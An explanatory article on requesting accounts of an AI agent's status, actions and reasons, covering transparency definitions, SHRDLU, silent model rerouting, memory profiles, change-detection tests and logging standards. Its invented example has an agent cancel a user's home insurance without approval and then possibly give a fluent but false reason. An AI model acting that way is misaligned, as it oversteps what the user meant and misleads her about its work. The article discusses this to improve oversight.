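# Accounts on request of what an AI system is doing and has done

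## What it means to ask an AI system for an account

An account of an AI system answers a person's request about the system's status, actions or reasons, in a form the person can use. Accounts are one part of what researchers and lawmakers call AI transparency, which also includes warning labels, technical manuals and safety audits. Unlike these, an account is given because somebody asked for it, and it usually covers one system over one period of time.

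Many of the systems that people now ask about run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that developers adjust by training it on text. It takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. By itself it can only write, so developers connect it to tools such as email, files or payment services to turn it into an agent, a system that carries out a task in a series of steps. Ordinary software gives the model the task and a description of the tools. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task ends. The software can also keep a log, which automatically records events in order as they happen.

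Most of an agent's steps happen out of sight, unlike a chatbot's answer, which people can check on the screen. In an invented example, a woman gives an agent access to her email and payment card, and on Tuesday she tells it to tidy up her subscriptions. The agent searches her inbox for recurring payments and cancels two streaming services, a magazine and her home insurance, which she pays for monthly. On Friday she asks what it did and why.

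### A definition and its wording

The best description of her request comes from work on robots. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) presented a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems for the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. They wrote that a stakeholder should be able to request "meaningful explanations of the system's status", "either at a specific moment or over ...", and to ask for the general principles by which the system decides. They credited this wording to *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017).

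The accepted manuscript of the 2017 paper has a different sentence, under which the end user should be able to request "accurate interpretations of the robot's capabilities, goals, and current progress" towards those goals, along with its sensory inputs, its reliability and reports of unexpected events. The words about a moment or a period do not appear there. Very similar words appear two years later in the abstract of Andreas Theodorou's doctoral thesis, *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, which defines transparency as the ability to request an accurate interpretation of an agent's status "at any point of time or over a specific period". So the definition that circulates with the date 2017 seems to be a later composite.

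The words about a period bring the woman's Friday question within the definition, since the 2017 list mostly concerns the present and only its "unexpected events" cover the past. The change from "accurate" to "meaningful" also matters, because a false explanation can be meaningful to the person who hears it. The P7001 drafters kept a requirement of truth in a neighbouring sentence, where they defined transparency as a transfer of honest information and explained that "honest" excludes anything false or deceptive. Anyone who quotes only the sentence about requests leaves out that requirement.

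### Who asks, about what, for which time, in what form

In the 2017 paper, the end user makes the request. P7001 sets a separate scale of transparency levels for each of five stakeholder groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and ties the right to ask to a person's standing to contest what the agent did. In its example of an agent that works as a secretary, a student who received too little supervision, or a collaborator whose confidential work the agent mishandled, can demand an answer even though neither uses the agent. The argument borrows from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, for whom a power is the ability to change somebody else's legal position. Here the affected person has the power to oblige another party to respond.

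That other party is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. In the insurance case, a mortgage lender that had required the cover could reasonably demand an explanation from the woman, and she could not give one without an account from whoever runs the agent. P7001's definition allows for this, because the information may come from the system or from its designers.

People need to be able to ask about a system's ordinary operation, not only about behaviour it flags as abnormal. Earlier researchers had often settled for alerts, in which a robot tells its user when it detects that it is behaving abnormally. Theodorou and colleagues granted that alerts have some use, since systems can often recognise an unexpected situation without being able to diagnose it. But they objected that a robot is not guaranteed to recognise its own misbehaviour, so the alert may only replace one black box with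 another. In the example, all of the agent's cancellations went through and no tool returned an error, so an alarm for abnormal behaviour would probably not have gone off.

A request can cover a moment, such as now or 10:42 on Tuesday, or a period, such as the past hour or month. A request about the past can be answered only if somebody had already stored the information.

The right form for an account depends on who it is for. In an example from Theodorou and colleagues, a developer may want to see a system's progress towards a goal action by action, while another user may prefer a simple completion bar. Showing everything to everyone at all times can make a system unusable. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that too much detail can delay an operator's decision at a critical moment. It also reports that no easily reusable, detailed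 definition of an explainable autonomous system exists, so it tells designers to work out the requirements afresh with every type of stakeholder.

### What falls short of an account

Several familiar kinds of disclosure are similar to an account. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of the OECD's AI principles, lists some of them separately: making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, helping them understand in general what such systems can do, and telling them which factors led to a particular output.

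The woman installed the agent herself, so a notice that AI is in use would be worthless to her. She could learn from general documentation that the agent can cancel services, but not that it cancelled her insurance. Theodorou and colleagues also objected that the Principles of Robotics of the EPSRC, a British research council, seemed to allow online manuals to count as transparency, which moves part of the burden to users, who must find, read and understand them.

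Testing a system's general behaviour has a similar limit, because it cannot establish what the system did on a particular occasion. *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) proposes checking a system against a policy by "asking" it, which means that an investigating program feeds it inputs and examines the outputs. The paper's worked example is a film recommender with a rule that certain under-represented films must lead to recommendations from at least ten genres. If similar inputs produce conflicting results, that is evidence against the system following the rule consistently. Such testing could show an auditor that an agent tends to treat insurance as a subscription, but not what happened on Tuesday.

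A raw log records what a system did on a particular occasion, and the P7001 drafters discussed whether that might be enough. Some doubted that the information should come with context and explanation, because a system that supplies context is interpreting events and may introduce bias or error. The worry is sound, but a log provides only the evidence for an account, and a non-expert who receives several hundred entries of tool calls still needs someone to explain what they mean. An account should therefore rest on a log that a doubtful reader can check.

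Finally, much of the literature on explainable AI deals with single decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The applicant knows about the refusal and wants the reason. The woman may not know that her insurance was among the cancellations, so she needs a history of the whole task before she can ask why it was cancelled.

### Three questions, three kinds of evidence

A request for an account can contain up to three questions: what the system is now, what it did, and why it did it.

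Someone with access to the running agent can establish what the system is now by inspecting its version, instructions, permissions, memory and unfinished tasks. This evidence goes out of date quickly. If the company behind the agent replaced the model on Wednesday, even a perfect description on Friday would describe a different system from the one that cancelled the policy.

Records made at the time show what the system did, and outside evidence can sometimes confirm them. The insurer, for example, will have its own note of the cancellation.

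Why the agent acted as it did is a question about causes, and records alone seldom answer it. Suppose the log shows that the agent read an email describing the insurance as a "monthly plan" shortly before cancelling it. The email may have led to the cancellation, or the agent might have cancelled anyway, and the order of the two events doesn't show which.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) plans separate tests for the record and the reasons. One hypothesis concerns whether the log is complete. A separate explainability test selects a preset number of the agent's autonomous acts at random and gives a human auditor only the trace of each act, which includes messages, recorded reasoning and a signed proof of evaluation. The auditor must justify the act from that trace, including which options the agent discarded and which policy authorised it. A log could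 contain every event and still fail this test. Passing would show that adequate grounds for the act were on file, but not that those grounds produced it.

### Why SHRDLU could answer exactly

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a thesis submitted in August 1970, could answer all three questions about itself within a very small world. It controlled a simulated robot arm that moved toy blocks on a display screen, and it took commands and questions in typed English. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, credited it with "a simple model of its own mentality".

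*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a sample dialogue in which a user questions a program about its surroundings and its actions. When the user asked what the box contained, the program listed the objects in it. When the user asked whether it had touched any pyramid before a certain move, it searched its memory of past events and named the green one. The user then asked why it had picked up an object, and asked why again after each answer. The program replied, in turn, that it did so to get rid of the object, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to stack up three blocks, and finally because the user had asked it to.

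When SHRDLU received a command, it broke the goal into subgoals, broke those into smaller ones, and kept selected parts of the resulting tree. It answered a "why" question by moving one step up the tree and a "how" question by listing the branches below. The answers were exact because the program read them from the goals that had driven the action, rather than inferring them with a separate procedure. It could also reject a false premise. When the user asked why it had dropped a block it had never dropped, it found no such event in memory and answered that it could not explain "a non-existent event".

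However, the program's accounts were exact only for what was in the tree. Winograd noted that the program could not examine the details of its own procedures, although these ultimately defined its capabilities. It could report that it cleared the cube to move it, but not why its rules broke up the task that way.

The robots behind the 2017 definition resembled SHRDLU in this respect. Their developers wrote the plans by hand, as hierarchies of prioritised goals and actions, and a display tool called ABOD3 highlighted each element as the robot's planner called it. It is realistic to demand an "accurate interpretation" of goals and progress where such a plan exists.

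A neural network has no such list. It turns input text into output text through long sequences of arithmetic on numbers set by training, and none of those numbers carries a label such as "goal: cancel the insurance". The agent built around the network does keep some readable records, including the user's instruction, perhaps a written to-do list, and the requests to its tools, so its history can be as definite as SHRDLU's. But the step from "tidy up my subscriptions" to cancelling an insurance policy happens inside the network. If the woman asks for a reason, the model will produce a fluent one, but it need not match what drove the action. Winfield and colleagues conceded that transparency might be very difficult to design into such systems, and left open whether a system counts as transparent if people can inspect all its parts without understanding the behaviour that emerges from them.

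Bryson and Theodorou (2019), in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, were more optimistic. They noted that after every death involving a driverless car up to that time, newspapers had shown within a week what the car perceived, how it categorised this, what it was doing and even why. This is good evidence that companies can keep detailed records when regulators insist. It probably applies less well to a language-model agent's reasons, because the agent may produce few readable intermediate results like those a car's perception system passes on.

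People outside robotics have also called for such information. In December 1998, C.-M. Karat published a list of computer users' rights in *Communications of the ACM*, which is reproduced on a Worcester Polytechnic Institute page. The list includes a right to "clear, understandable, and accurate information" about the task a system is performing and its progress, and a right to a thoughtful and helpful response from the technology provider when a user raises a concern. The first right covers work in progress, so it would have helped the woman on Tuesday, while the agent was still running. By Friday, she would have had to rely on the second.

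### Four tests of an account

Karat's adjectives already contain two of the standards by which one can judge an account. Four are needed:

- An account is accurate if every statement in it is true, including what it states about reasons.
- It is complete if it covers every event that falls within the request.
- It is intelligible if the person who asked can understand it and act on it.
- It is affordable if somebody can produce and check it at a cost in money, time and effort that the people involved can bear.

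The insurance case shows how easily an account can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose that on Friday the agent replies that it cancelled two streaming services and a magazine. The reply is true, clear and cost almost nothing to produce, but it omits the insurance, the one cancellation that could ruin her. If the company sends her the entire log instead, she may have a complete and accurate record that she cannot read. Or the agent might list all four cancellations and say it dropped the insurance because she no longer needed it, when it had only matched the words "monthly plan". That reply is easy to follow and includes every cancellation, but it gives the wrong reason. An engineer who spent two days rerunning Tuesday's task under different conditions might get closer to the truth, but the work would cost well over the annual premium.

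*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) likewise treats correctness and understandability as separate requirements for explanations, and adds that a system must be able to prove that its reports are correct. Some writers doubt that one explanation can satisfy both. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), any human-friendly explanation from a sufficiently complex system must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie".

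The pessimistic claim seems too strong for accounts of actions. "The agent cancelled four services, and one was your home insurance" leaves out hundreds of details but contains nothing false. It is also complete in the relevant sense, because completeness depends on what the person asked. Bryson and Theodorou similarly wrote that the goal of transparency is never complete comprehension, only enough information to keep humans accountable. The claim is harder to dismiss for accounts of a system's reasons, since nobody has a guaranteed way to compress a neural network's computation into one sentence without distorting it.

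Intelligibility also depends on how an account is organised, as well as on short words. Winograd returned to the subject in a 1986 book with Flores. According to the researcher Mihály Héder, the book's main message was that a system should reflect how its users mentally organise the matter at hand. The woman thinks in terms of what she pays for and what she would miss, but a chronological list of tool calls isn't divided that way.

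Affordability gets less attention in definitions, although Theodorou called for "affordable easy-to-use tools". Aler Tubella and colleagues listed reasons a developer may be unable or unwilling to provide transparency: the algorithm may be hard to explain, the mechanism may cost too much, or disclosure may expose trade secrets or violate somebody's privacy. They also observed that nearly every AI technique needs its own transparency method, so the expense recurs as the technology changes. Much of the cost arises before anyone asks a question. If the agent's developer decided not to store Tuesday's tool calls, the woman may still learn of the cancellation from her insurer, but spending money on Friday won't recover the steps that led to it.

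## The system's status at a given moment

An AI system's status at a given moment consists of the model that is running, the instructions and memory it is using, the tools it may use, and the work it has under way. The 2017 robot definition lists some of this under other names, such as capabilities, goals and progress. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, wanted an "always-on mechanism" to report such things. A current agent's status has seven parts, and usually no single party knows all of them. The provider knows which model is running, the operator (the company that runs the product) wrote the standing instructions, and a bank may be the only one that knows how much the payment card can spend.

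The last column of the table is based on the companies' own documentation from August to November 2026, mainly OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Part of status | Where it sits | Who can read it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Provider's servers | Provider; developers get a model name with each reply | ChatGPT and Claude: the model's name in a menu |
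| Instructions | Operator's software (standing instructions); the conversation and settings (the user's own) | Operator and usually provider; the user for her own | Her own instructions, and the operator's only if it publishes them |
| Stored memory | Provider's database | Provider | ChatGPT: a summary |
| Tools and permissions | Agent's settings and each connected service | User; administrators in a company workspace | ChatGPT: the apps she connected, and browser data in the settings |
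| Tasks in progress | Agent's software | Operator and user | ChatGPT: scheduled tasks and their instructions |
| Pending approvals | Agent's software | Operator and user | ChatGPT Work: the action waits until she reviews it |
| Spending limits | Provider's billing system (model use); bank or payment service (money) | Each holder, and the user | ChatGPT: remaining model use and reset time |

The first row is less informative than it looks, because a model can change while its name stays the same. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT's ordinary chat, but people who chose that name in Codex, its coding product, or ChatGPT Work, its agent product, still got the July model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two by month of release. On 29 October the company replaced GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, and kept the name. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde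 más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own report showed that the new version made factual errors more often on all six of its measures. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. In mid-November OpenAI's help page still named GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model, so a user who looked it up would probably have got the wrong answer.

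Developers who use a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, can often request a fixed version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes these "snapshots" as a way to keep behaviour consistent, but the only one it lists for Astra has no date in its name. A developer can't tell from the name alone whether the model has changed since last month.

Permissions can also outlast the task a person granted them for. ChatGPT Work can log in to some websites with the user's help, and the session may stay open for later tasks. It can start a task by itself when a new email arrives. For spending, OpenAI directs users to a settings page that shows how much model use they have left, which is separate from how much an agent may charge to someone's card.

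### Configured and learned status

Everything in the table is configured status. It sits in a file, a database or a setting, and software can copy it out exactly.

Learned status is what the model, as a result of training, represents about its task and in effect pursues. The network's numbers are unlabelled, so somebody has to infer from the model's behaviour, or from measurements inside the network, whether it counts home insurance as a subscription, and the inference can be wrong. A status report should therefore give a permission as a fact and a learned tendency as an estimate, along with the method used to make the estimate. Reliability, which the 2017 definition included, is also an estimate. OpenAI's error rates for GPT-6 Luna come from tests of one version and are weak evidence about the next.

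An outsider who notices a change in behaviour often can't tell which kind of status has changed. In August 2026 a journalist found that ChatGPT had begun to swear in a casual chat about a television series, and he considered several explanations in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*. OpenAI had updated its published rules for model behaviour that week, and these discourage swearing by default but allow it when context or "user history" supports it. OpenAI had also been training its models to match a user's tone. He thought the tone of his own chat was the most likely trigger, but he couldn't say whether OpenAI had intended the change. Two status reports dated a week apart would have narrowed this down. If both had shown the same model version and operator's instructions, the cause would probably have been in his conversation or his stored history.

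### When another model answers

The model that answers is sometimes different from the one the user selected. Providers reroute some requests because the user has reached a limit, or because they don't want a powerful model to handle dangerous subjects. A fallback is a switch to a second model because the first is unavailable or a safety check has blocked it.

Anthropic runs automatic checks on every request to Claude Opus 5.5 and on everything else the model reads, including memory, files and search results. Flagged questions about virology go to the less capable Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, a label on the reply names the model that answered, and the model menu stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched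 models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the same arrangement for its Fable models. Developers have to name the fallback models themselves, and the sample request in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* checks which model replied.

Anthropic was less open when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It had limited the model's effectiveness on some requests about building advanced language models, and disclosed in the launch's technical report that this was "not visible to the user". It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry (Willison, 2026), Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. Fable 5 itself still answered these requests, so a label naming the model would have been correct even though the user was receiving deliberately weakened help. A status report therefore needs to list active restrictions as well as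 the model.

OpenAI gives users less information. When someone reaches a limit on the settings that make ChatGPT think for longer, it "may continue with another available model". Subscribers to the $200 plan drop from GPT-6 Pro to a GPT-5.6 setting when their weekly allowance runs out. In October OpenAI also stated on the same page that ChatGPT could switch automatically for safety. That sentence was gone by mid-November, but its removal doesn't show that the switching had stopped. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists suspicious account activity as a possible reason for a "temporary downgrade", and tells users only that they "may" receive a notification. OpenAI wrote in *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, that it sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 and was still refining its notifications.

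In July and August 2026, paying customers complained on OpenAI's forum that their models had been downgraded without notice. In the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, several people described selecting GPT-5.6 Pro and then inspecting the data that OpenAI's servers sent back. The data listed the selected model as "gpt-5-6-pro", but a field called "resolved_model_slug" read "gpt-5-5-mini", while the screen still showed Pro. One customer gave the same prompt to five settings and had the answers ranked blind. Pro's answer came last, below that of the fastest setting. That test used only one prompt, so it proves little. The server data is stronger evidence, although nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed what the field means.

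The reply that closed the thread, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, didn't explain the field either. It attributed access limits to "account activity" and gave no details of the checks. In a second thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one user reported four days of silent downgrading before a banner about suspicious activity appeared.

Another customer reported in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* that he found both model names in an export of his own data. His screen did show the older model's name. If the two fields in the export mean what they seem to, OpenAI already stores the selected model and the answering model for each message, and it could show users both with almost no extra work.

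### A profile that the user sees in part

Part of ChatGPT's memory used to work like a list. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* says users could explicitly ask ChatGPT to remember details, and could separately let it draw on past chats. Now a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out information from a user's conversations. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes the result as an evolving profile.

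Users see a summary of ChatGPT's memory, which may not include every detail or source the memory can draw on, according to OpenAI's Memory FAQ. A forum reply in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* paraphrases the reasons, saying that some details may be less relevant or not appropriate to show in that view. A user can correct the summary, but the option "Don't mention this again" only makes the subject come up less often and leaves the original source in place. Another option deletes the remembered information shown in the summary, but it also turns memory off and doesn't delete past chats.

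The hidden part matters because the profile can be wrong, and users can't correct errors they can't see. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and accuracy over long periods rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. If the recall figure means what its name suggests, recall still fails for about one item in six.

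One customer objected in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that he had used the old list as a "lightweight configuration layer". His objection is fair, because he could check that list line by line against what he had asked for, whereas the new summary condenses conclusions that a model drew about him. Those conclusions are still stored as data, so OpenAI could presumably show all of it. Most people wouldn't read that much, so it makes sense to show a summary first, but that is a weak reason to withhold the rest. OpenAI also suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer again comes from a model, with no guarantee that it is complete.

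Memory can also affect which model answers. Anthropic warns that content a user never typed, including stored memory, can trigger a switch to a fallback model. It promises to notify the user of the switch, but does not promise that the notice will identify what triggered it.

### Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Someone who doesn't trust the label can test the model. Comparing one answer from each of two dates can't show whether the model changed, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, from calculated probabilities. Testers therefore send the same prompt many times on each date and compare how often each answer appears. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames this as a hypothesis test of whether the model's parameters are the same on both dates (θ₀ = θ₁) or different (θ₀ ≠ θ₁), using only the first token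 of each reply.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model begins its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time, and that its replacement does so 50% of the time. With *n* queries on each date, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / *n*) = 0.7 / √*n*.

With 100 queries, the standard error is 0.07, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.10. With 1,000 queries, the standard error falls to 0.022, and chance would almost never produce the same gap, which is now about 4.5 standard errors.

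Some APIs return the probabilities themselves, in logarithmic form, so a tester doesn't have to estimate them by counting answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a very cheap test that uses them. The researchers sent one token, asked for one token back, and recorded the log probabilities. These vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers used simple statistics to separate that noise from a real change. They tried the method on models they had altered themselves, some only slightly. It detected a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, which is a single adjustment in further training, and it consistently caught changes that existing monitoring methods missed. The test can't be used on the many APIs that don't return log probabilities.

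Testers can also use ordinary text to tell models apart. According to *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), a few thousand tokens of output are enough to separate one family of models from another by tens of standard deviations. The forum complaints were about two models from the same company, which may be harder to tell apart.

Substitution is much harder to detect when it affects only some requests. If the provider in the invented example sends 5% of requests to the replacement, the share of replies that begin with "Yes" falls from 60% to 59.5%. For that gap to equal two standard errors, a tester needs about 77,000 queries on each date, compared with about 200 for a complete replacement. Honest providers also change their outputs, for instance by adjusting the randomness of token choice or editing the default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company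 TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by examining individual replies. An honest change of settings tends to shift a whole batch of replies, while a substitute model adds a few that would be very unusual for the advertised one. The researchers report that the method detects low rates of substitution with few queries and keeps false alarms under control, both on real API responses and on mixtures they made.

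A positive result from a change detector doesn't identify the cause, because further training, compression of the model and a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) can all shift the outputs. A negative result covers only the prompts and the account the tester used. If a provider downgrades accounts it finds suspicious, or weakens answers on one subject, a tester with a clean account and harmless prompts will find nothing. None of these tests can establish which model answered a particular past message. For that, a user needs the provider's record, ideally with proof from the hardware of which software ran.

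### The woman's status report on Tuesday morning

The agent that cancelled the home insurance could have given the following report at 10:42 on Tuesday, after it searched the inbox and before it cancelled anything. The details are invented.

| Line | Status at 10:42 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Selected and answering: the same model, version of 2 November | Provider's record |
| Active restrictions | None | Provider's record |
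| Operator's instructions | Finish the task with as few questions as possible | Operator's file |
| User's instruction | Tidy up my subscriptions | Conversation |
| Memory | Wants to cut monthly spending (inferred from a chat in September); other details may exist | Memory summary |
| Tools and permissions | Email: read and send. Card: pay. May cancel services without asking | Agent's settings |
| **Task in progress (the warning)** | **Next: cancel two streaming services, a magazine and home insurance** | **Agent's to-do list** |
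| Pending approvals | None | Agent's settings |
| Spending limit | $50 per payment | Payment service |
| Treats insurance as a subscription? | Unknown; nobody has tested this | Would need an estimate |

She would have seen the danger in the line on the task in progress, which takes no technical knowledge to understand. The spending limit didn't protect her, because canceling a policy costs nothing. "Pending approvals: none" meant that the system could act on the to-do list and contact the insurer without anyone's approval, although it sounds reassuring.

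She would also have had to look at the right time. Some agents cancel each service as soon as they find it, so she might never be able to see the whole list while she could still stop the agent. If the operator had required approval for cancellations, the agent would have had to show her the insurance before cancelling it, even if she hadn't asked for a report.

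## The record of what the system did over a period

The woman's status report from 10:42 on Tuesday was out of date as soon as the first cancellation went through. On Friday she needs a history of the agent's inputs, actions and changes over the whole task. How much of it she can get depends on what the agent's log recorded at the time.

### What one entry contains

Each entry in an agent's log describes one step and needs about nine fields.

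| Field | What it holds | The problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time, to the second or finer | Nobody can order the steps or match them with outside records |
| Actor | The user, a particular agent or another program | Several agents look like one |
| Instruction | The request behind the step, in its original words | Nobody can compare the act with the request |
| Model call | The exact model version, the text it received and the text it wrote | Nobody can tell which model acted or what it had read |
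| Tool called | The tool's name, such as email search | The kind of action is unknown |
| Parameters | The details sent to the tool, such as a policy number | The action is known but not its object |
| Result | What the tool sent back, including errors | A failed attempt looks like a success |
| Approval | Who allowed the step, or the setting that made approval unnecessary | Nobody can tell whether a person agreed to it |
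| Parent step | The number of the entry that led to this one | Steps from different tasks run together |

The insurance case could produce the entries below, whose details are invented. Entries 5 and 6, for the second streaming service and the magazine, look like entry 4. A real log would also record a model call before each tool use.

| No. | Time | Actor | Step | Parameters | Result | Approval | Parent |
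|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:38:05 | User | Instruction | "Tidy up my subscriptions" | Task started | – | – |
| 2 | 10:39:20 | Agent | Tool: email search | Recurring payments, past 12 months | Four services; the insurer's email mentions a "monthly plan" | Not required | 1 |
| 3 | 10:41:10 | Agent | Model call, version of 2 November | Entries 1 and 2, operator's instructions | To-do list: cancel all four | Not required | 2 |
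| 4 | 10:43:02 | Agent | Tool: cancel service | First streaming service | Confirmed; ends 30 November | Not required | 3 |
| 7 | 10:46:31 | Agent | Tool: cancel service | Home insurance, policy number | Confirmed; cover ends at midnight | Not required | 3 |

She can see from entries 4 to 7 what the agent cancelled. The result in entry 7 is the most urgent because it means her home has been uninsured since Tuesday night. The approval column shows that nobody approved any of the cancellations individually. The parent links lead back from entry 7 to her own four-word instruction.

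Entry 3 also preserves part of the agent's status, so if the company replaced the model on Wednesday, the version that planned the cancellations would still be on record. She can also see that the insurer's email was in the text the model received before it wrote the list, but not whether the email affected the list.

### From the flight recorder to the ethical black box

Flight data recorders came into use on larger aircraft in 1958. The early ones stored little more than navigation data and control movements, while a modern one stores more than 1,000 parameters, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Cars and lorries also have recorders, and a standard for them has existed since 2004.

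In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they called an ethical black box. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, from the same year, the box would record the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that does its ethical reasoning. They hoped that after an accident an investigator could use the record to discover exactly why the robot had decided wrongly.

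The 2022 paper turns the proposal into a draft open standard for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. Each recorder holds one record about the robot, including its name, manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person. A second record gives the number of entries in the store and the dates of the oldest and newest. The other records hold operational data: motor positions, sensor readings, battery level, sound clips, camera images, users' commands and the robot's replies. One field holds a code for the robot's decision, with space for a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left, and the reason given is "obstacle detected".

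Motors and short-range sensors might produce a record every two seconds and a camera one every ten. When the store is full, new records overwrite the oldest. A recorder with room for 400 records, the number in the draft's example, would cover about 13 minutes if it wrote one every two seconds. That may be enough for an accident investigator, who mostly cares about the last few minutes, but it would be useless to somebody asking about the past month. The second record at least shows how far back the store goes, and an agent's log should too.

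The draft's main weakness is that nearly all the operational fields are optional, and so is the reason for a decision. A robot could follow the format while recording little more than the time and a checksum (a short code that reveals accidental corruption).

Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues also wanted robots to use the record to answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledged in a footnote that a robot reading its own recorder would break the one-way rule. A software agent could avoid this conflict if a separate program read the log and answered the user.

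### Formats and standards for agents

The simplest record of a software agent is a transcript. It contains the model's input and output text in order, including instructions, reasoning, requests to tools and their results. Producing it takes little extra work, since the software must already assemble most of this text for the next model call. However, a transcript may lack some of the nine fields, and the time of each step is easy to leave out.

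A trace has more structure. OpenTelemetry, an open-source format for monitoring software, divides a trace into "spans". Each span covers one operation and has an identifier, the identifier of its parent span, start and end times, and a list of named details. One span might cover the woman's whole task, with smaller spans inside it for each model call and tool use.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardise the names of such details so that different monitoring programs can read them. In 2025, they advised against recording prompts and tool parameters by default, partly because these can contain sensitive information. A developer who followed that default would have a tree of the steps in Tuesday's task, showing that a tool called "cancel service" ran four times but not the names of the services.

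Two standards on logging are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and prEN 18229-1 is a European counterpart meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. According to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), voting on the draft international standard ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* reported on 5 June 2026 that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage. The European standard was then at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft.

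According to its public abstract on StandICT.eu, the international standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events, with an information model to support them. Organisations are to use it with a risk management system.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the European draft, and it makes parts of the international standard binding on anyone who follows it. Its free sample gives the scope, some definitions and the headings of the requirements. Under those headings, organisations must identify which events to log and keep reassessing the choice. Further headings cover storage, retention, protection and privacy. The events fall under several purposes:

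- analysing hazardous situations
- spotting changes that may amount to a substantial modification of the system
- monitoring the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

The records of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, have extra headings for the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review the results.

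No heading mentions answering a user or an affected person. The draft also uses the AI Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The woman is therefore not a deployer, and a log designed to help deployers may not help her. Still, if her agent's provider followed the standard, the evidence would be more likely to exist when she asked for it.

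### What products let users see

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It drew on public documents, demonstrations and companies' corrections, and did not test the agents' behaviour. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions with a visible chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only notified users who reached a limit. These counts may overlap, because an agent can show its steps without reporting its overall usage.

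For many of the business agents, public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. Only four companies sent substantive comments, so the survey may have missed some features. The counts also don't separate a trace visible while the agent works from a history that a user can retrieve three days later, which is what the woman needs.

A data export can contain details that the screen doesn't show. The ChatGPT customer who suspected that an older model was answering him found the names of both models in his export. But an export covers only what one company stored, and several companies may have contributed to one agent. When a business builds an agent on the software company HubSpot's platform, the model comes from OpenAI, and Staufer and colleagues noted that neither the platform nor the business can fully see what the other contributed. A full history of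 that agent's work would have to combine records from more than one company.

The insurer's records could fill some gaps if they identify the agent. Of the 30 agents, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. If one of those six cancelled the customer's policy, the insurer's log might show only that she had signed in and cancelled it. Only ChatGPT Agent digitally signed its web requests, which lets a website verify where they came from.

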